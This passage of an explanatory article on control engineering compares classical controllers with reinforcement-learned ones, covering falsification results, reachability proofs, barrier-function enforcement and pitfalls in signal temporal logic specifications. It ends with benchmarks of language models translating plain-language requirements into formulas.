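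For automatic parking, by contrast, the classical controller met the hard safety requirement. A learned controller trained with DDPG recovered well from disturbances but violated the safety requirement.

The table shows the falsification results for six of the systems. Each figure is the number of successful trials, out of 30, by the falsifier that did best against that controller.

| System | Classical controller | Learned controllers |
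|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | DDPG 1, SAC 9, TD3 25 |
| Lane keeping | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30, SAC 30 |
| Parking | 0 | DDPG 30, TD3 30 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Fuel control | 11 | DDPG 0, PPO 30, A2C 30 |
| Steam condenser | 30 | DDPG 0, PPO 0, A2C 0 |

Neither learned nor classical controllers are safer overall. The choice of learning algorithm mattered as much as the choice between the two kinds. In fuel control and lane keeping, one learned controller passed all 30 trials, while the other learned controllers failed every trial.

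The fuel-control results also show that a designer who used only one falsifier would have cleared at least one faulty controller. The learned controllers for this system had done well on hard safety in the random runs. A falsifier based on the Nelder-Mead method then found violations by the PPO and A2C controllers in all 30 trials, after about seven simulations on average. A second falsifier found violations in 10 and 4 trials, respectively, and the other two found none, although each could run up to 9,000 simulations per controller. Only those last two falsifiers found violations by the classical fuel controller, in 9 and 11 trials.

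Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsifiers are not effective enough for learned controllers. Their results support this for individual falsifiers. But where all four falsifiers found no violations, as with the learned controllers for the chemical reactor, the controllers may be correct, and falsification alone cannot show whether they are.

Some of the falsifiers' successes are also uninformative. Song and colleagues planned to test only controllers that had never violated hard safety in the random runs, but their results include three that had: the PID controllers for the condenser and the water tank, and the DDPG controller for parking. The condenser's PID controller and both learned parking controllers failed in the first simulation of every trial, before any search could begin. The wind-turbine results are hard to reconcile with each other. In the text, Song and colleagues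 rate the learned controllers below the classical one on hard safety in the random runs, yet the Nelder-Mead falsifier made the classical controller fail in all 30 trials and the learned ones in none.

Song and colleagues also report that no controller met its safety requirements merely by doing as little as possible. But they specified the liveness requirement that tests for this in only four of the nine systems, and the requirement is weak. In cruise control, a car that rolled forward briefly and then stopped would satisfy it.

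They then combined learned and classical controllers, for example by switching between them according to the size of the error, and they consider this approach promising. None of the combinations for the water tank failed in falsification. But for the chemical reactor, the combination that switched according to the situation failed in up to 11 of 30 trials, although the learned controllers had never failed on their own. A combination therefore needs to be tested even if the controllers in it have already been tested separately.

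### Proving that no run can fail

Reachability analysis covers all runs at once. It starts from the set of possible starting states and calculates a set containing every state the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes a forbidden state, no run can violate the requirement.

Suppose the controller reduces the error to 40% of its previous value at each step, and a disturbance can shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. The output starts somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1, with a reference of 1. The error then stays within these limits:

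| Step | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1.100 |
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 5 | −0.007 | 0.028 |

After that, the limits approach −0.017 and 0.017. The output therefore never exceeds 1.1 and stays within 0.05 of the reference from step 4 onwards, so every run satisfies the six-trace specification. No number of random tests could show this, because there are infinitely many combinations of starting value and disturbance.

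The sets are hard to keep small. The rule in the example is $y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.6\,(1-y_t) + w_t$, where $w_t$ is the disturbance. A crude calculation might find the ranges of $y_t$ and the command $0.6\,(1-y_t)$ separately and add them, which would allow for a high output combined with the command for a low one. That combination cannot happen. The width of the set would grow by more than 60% per step instead of shrinking, and by step 4 the calculated range would extend about 0.75 on either side of its centre. The calculation could then no longer prove the controller safe, although the controller's behaviour would be the same.

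With a neural network, the calculation also has to bound the network's output for a range of inputs, and any looseness in that bound carries over to the next step. Larger networks, more state variables and longer runs therefore make a proof harder. Song and colleagues noted in 2022 that verification studies usually used simple benchmarks because the methods scale poorly. Manganaris and colleagues still describe the growing complexity of learned policies as a fundamental constraint on how much confidence designers can have in them.

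A proof also covers only the model. If the real disturbance can reach 0.03 instead of 0.01, the largest error at step 4 rises to about 0.077, and the controller in the example may leave its band.

### Retraining on counterexamples

After finding a counterexample, the designer can add its starting state and disturbance to the training runs and train again. This helps if that situation was rare in training, or if the controller had learned the wrong response to it.

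More training on a counterexample does not help with a residual failure. If the counterexample leads to trace C and the reward is squared error, more training on the same input will reinforce C. The designer can check whether the fault lies in the reward or in too little training by comparing the failed run with a correct run for the same input. If the failed run has the higher return, the reward needs to change, but if the correct run does, more training may be enough.

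A counterexample is no longer a useful test once the controller has been retrained on it. The controller may pass on that input but still fail on a slightly different one, or on an input it handled correctly before. The designer therefore has to repeat the falsification and run new random tests.

### Enforcing the specification at runtime

A designer can also prevent the controller from issuing commands that would lead to a violation. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) do this in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*. Before learning starts, they model the controller and its environment as players in a turn-based game and calculate a permissive strategy, which lists, for each situation, commands that keep the formula satisfied whatever the environment does. The learner then chooses only among these commands, so it cannot violate the formula even if the reward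 is badly designed.

The method requires a finite, deterministic model, so a designer would have to divide a continuous plant into finitely many states. The learned strategy may also fall short of the best one, and sometimes no best strategy exists. Wen and colleagues give an example in which the controller earns 10 points for every step it stays in one state but must eventually move to another. Any correct strategy could earn more by waiting one step longer. A deadline for the move would solve this problem.

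For continuous plants, a common tool is the control barrier function, which limits how fast the output may approach a boundary. Suppose the command $u$ sets the rate at which the output changes, and the output must stay below 1.1. The designer requires

$$u \le p\,(1.1 - y)$$

With $p = 2$, the output may rise by at most 1.2 per second when it is at 0.5, by 0.2 per second when it is at 1, and not at all when it is at 1.1. If the learned controller's command exceeds the limit, an optimiser replaces it with the nearest permitted one. A larger $p$ lets the controller approach the boundary faster and brake later.

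Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, build such limits into a neural-network controller for STL formulas. They argue that training on robustness alone guarantees nothing, because it may settle on a poor solution, and because a policy that succeeds in training may fail from a starting state it was not trained on. Their method applies the limits during both training and use, so the learner adapts to them.

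The limits can conflict with each other or with what the actuator can do. If a formula requires the output to reach 0.95 within four seconds and the actuator can raise it by only 0.2 per second, no command satisfies every limit. Liu and colleagues therefore train additional networks to adjust parameters such as $p$ during the run, using a score that combines robustness with whether a permitted command exists. They report that the controller kept high robustness in simulation, even under tight command limits.

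The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the plant in which the command affects the rate of change linearly. The method also excludes "or", "until" and nested operators such as "eventually always". It could enforce the six-trace specification, but not the condenser's steady-state requirement, which has the form "eventually always".

### Correct formulas that accept the wrong behaviour

All these checks take the formula as given. Trace E satisfies the six-trace formula, so a falsifier would find nothing wrong with it, verification would prove it correct, and runtime enforcement would never intervene. Yet its constant oscillation may wear out the actuator. To rule this out, the designer could record the change since the previous sample as another signal $d$ and add

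$$G_{[5,10]}\,(0.02 - |d| \ge 0)$$

E changes by 0.08 each second, so its robustness would fall from 0.01 to −0.06. D does not change after $t=4$ and would still pass.

Another common mistake involves requirements of the form "whenever $a$ happens, $b$ must eventually follow". A controller can satisfy such a requirement by making sure that $a$ never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Suppose the designer requires that whenever the output reaches 0.5, it must enter its settling band within four seconds:

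$$G_{[0,6]}\,\big((y - 0.5 \ge 0) \rightarrow F_{[0,4]}\,(0.05 - |1-y| \ge 0)\big)$$

Trace A never leaves 0, so it satisfies this formula. It also has the highest robustness of the six traces, so a learner that maximised robustness would learn to do nothing. "If $a$ then $b$" means "not $a$, or $b$", and the robustness of the formula is the larger of the scores for those two parts. A scores 0.5 on "not $a$" because it is always 0.5 below the trigger. D has a robustness of only 0.05, because it reaches the trigger and its settling margin cannot be larger than that.

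The designer can require the trigger to happen at least once by adding $F_{[0,6]}\,(y-0.5 \ge 0)$, which would give A a robustness of −0.5. If the environment causes the trigger, the designer cannot demand it from the controller and has to make it happen in the tests. For example, Krasowski and colleagues' specification requires a robot to turn away in a particular manner whenever it is about to come too close to an obstacle in front of it. If the obstacle came close in only five of 100 test runs and the robot responded correctly each time, only those five runs would be evidence that it turns away as required. The failure rate in such situations could still be as high as 45% at the same 95% confidence. A test report should therefore include how often each trigger occurred.

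Vacuous satisfaction can be what the designer wants, as when a recovery requirement is satisfied because the system never leaves its acceptable range. But Song and colleagues measure recovery as the number of successful returns divided by the number of departures, which is undefined if the system never leaves the range.

The opposite problem is a set of requirements that no trace can satisfy. If the designer adds a rule that the output may rise by at most 0.2 per second, an output that starts at 0 can reach only 0.8 by $t=4$, so it cannot be inside the band. This conflict is easy to find in two short formulas, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficiently checking whether a whole set of STL requirements is consistent as an important open problem.

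### How well people judge formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can catch such mistakes by reading a formula carefully. Their 62 participants judged formulas that restricted the moves of one team in a simple game of capture the flag. For each formula and starting position, they had to decide whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose.

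Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to call specifications valid. When a specification allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right, the error that matters most for safety.

The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred it. Formula length also had no significant effect, but the longest formula had only 49 symbols.

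The 45% is not an estimate of how often control engineers misread their own formulas, because the task was new to everyone and most participants were not engineers. Participants also had to consider every plan that the formula allowed, which is harder than checking a single trace, but a designer who approves a specification has to make the same kind of judgement. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in linear temporal logic judged single traces. Those participants were more accurate, but they too had more trouble recognising traces that did not match the formula.

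Little evidence supports the belief that formulas are easy to understand. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

### Translating plain language into formulas

Engineers usually write requirements in ordinary language first, and someone then has to translate them. Suppose an aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more at some moment within half an hour. In metres and seconds, this becomes

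$$F_{[0,1800]}\,\big((\text{altitude} > 3048) \wedge (\text{speed} \ge 102.89)\big)$$

The translator has to choose the right operator, identify the signals and convert three quantities. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a valid formula with a different meaning.

Large language models are now the most common tool for such translations, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately several models translate into STL. On DeepSTL, an older set of English sentences generated from a grammar, their small model, trained for the task, produced the reference formula in 81% of cases, up from 11% before training. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 66% and GPT-5.4 in 52%.

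Ye and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, with physical units, arithmetic and real signal names. Their full system, which uses separate tools for calculations, matched the reference in 51% of the English cases, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. This comparison is unfair to the general models because a formula can be correct without matching the reference exactly. When people judged the meaning of 100 translations from English by each system, both scored 53% and DeepSeek-V4 scored 50%, a difference that could easily be chance with samples of this size. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates, the three systems matched the reference in 51% to 54% of cases. The special training made a small model as good as much larger ones, but all of them still got nearly half of the requirements wrong.

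Many of the errors arise in matching the words to the right signals. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, point out that translators had reached almost perfect scores on benchmarks that ignored this step. *GinSign* (2025) reports that two earlier translators for linear temporal logic produced the right logical structure in 95% to 100% of cases, but their accuracy fell to between 39% and 74% when every condition also had to refer to the right part of the system.

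Simple automatic checks do not catch most of these errors. In tests of another translator, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of all outputs were well-formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. Only 27.8% of all outputs had the intended meaning, so at most a third of the formulas that passed the checks were correct. That was the best result among the systems compared, which included several general language models from before 2026.

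Examples may be easier to judge than formulas. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people sample runs alongside a specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) learns the formula itself from a person who only labels traces and answers questions in plain language. The six traces could be used this way. The original specification and the version with a limit on $d$ both accept D and reject A, B and C, but only one accepts E. Asking the designer whether E is acceptable would settle which formula to use without requiring the designer to read either one.
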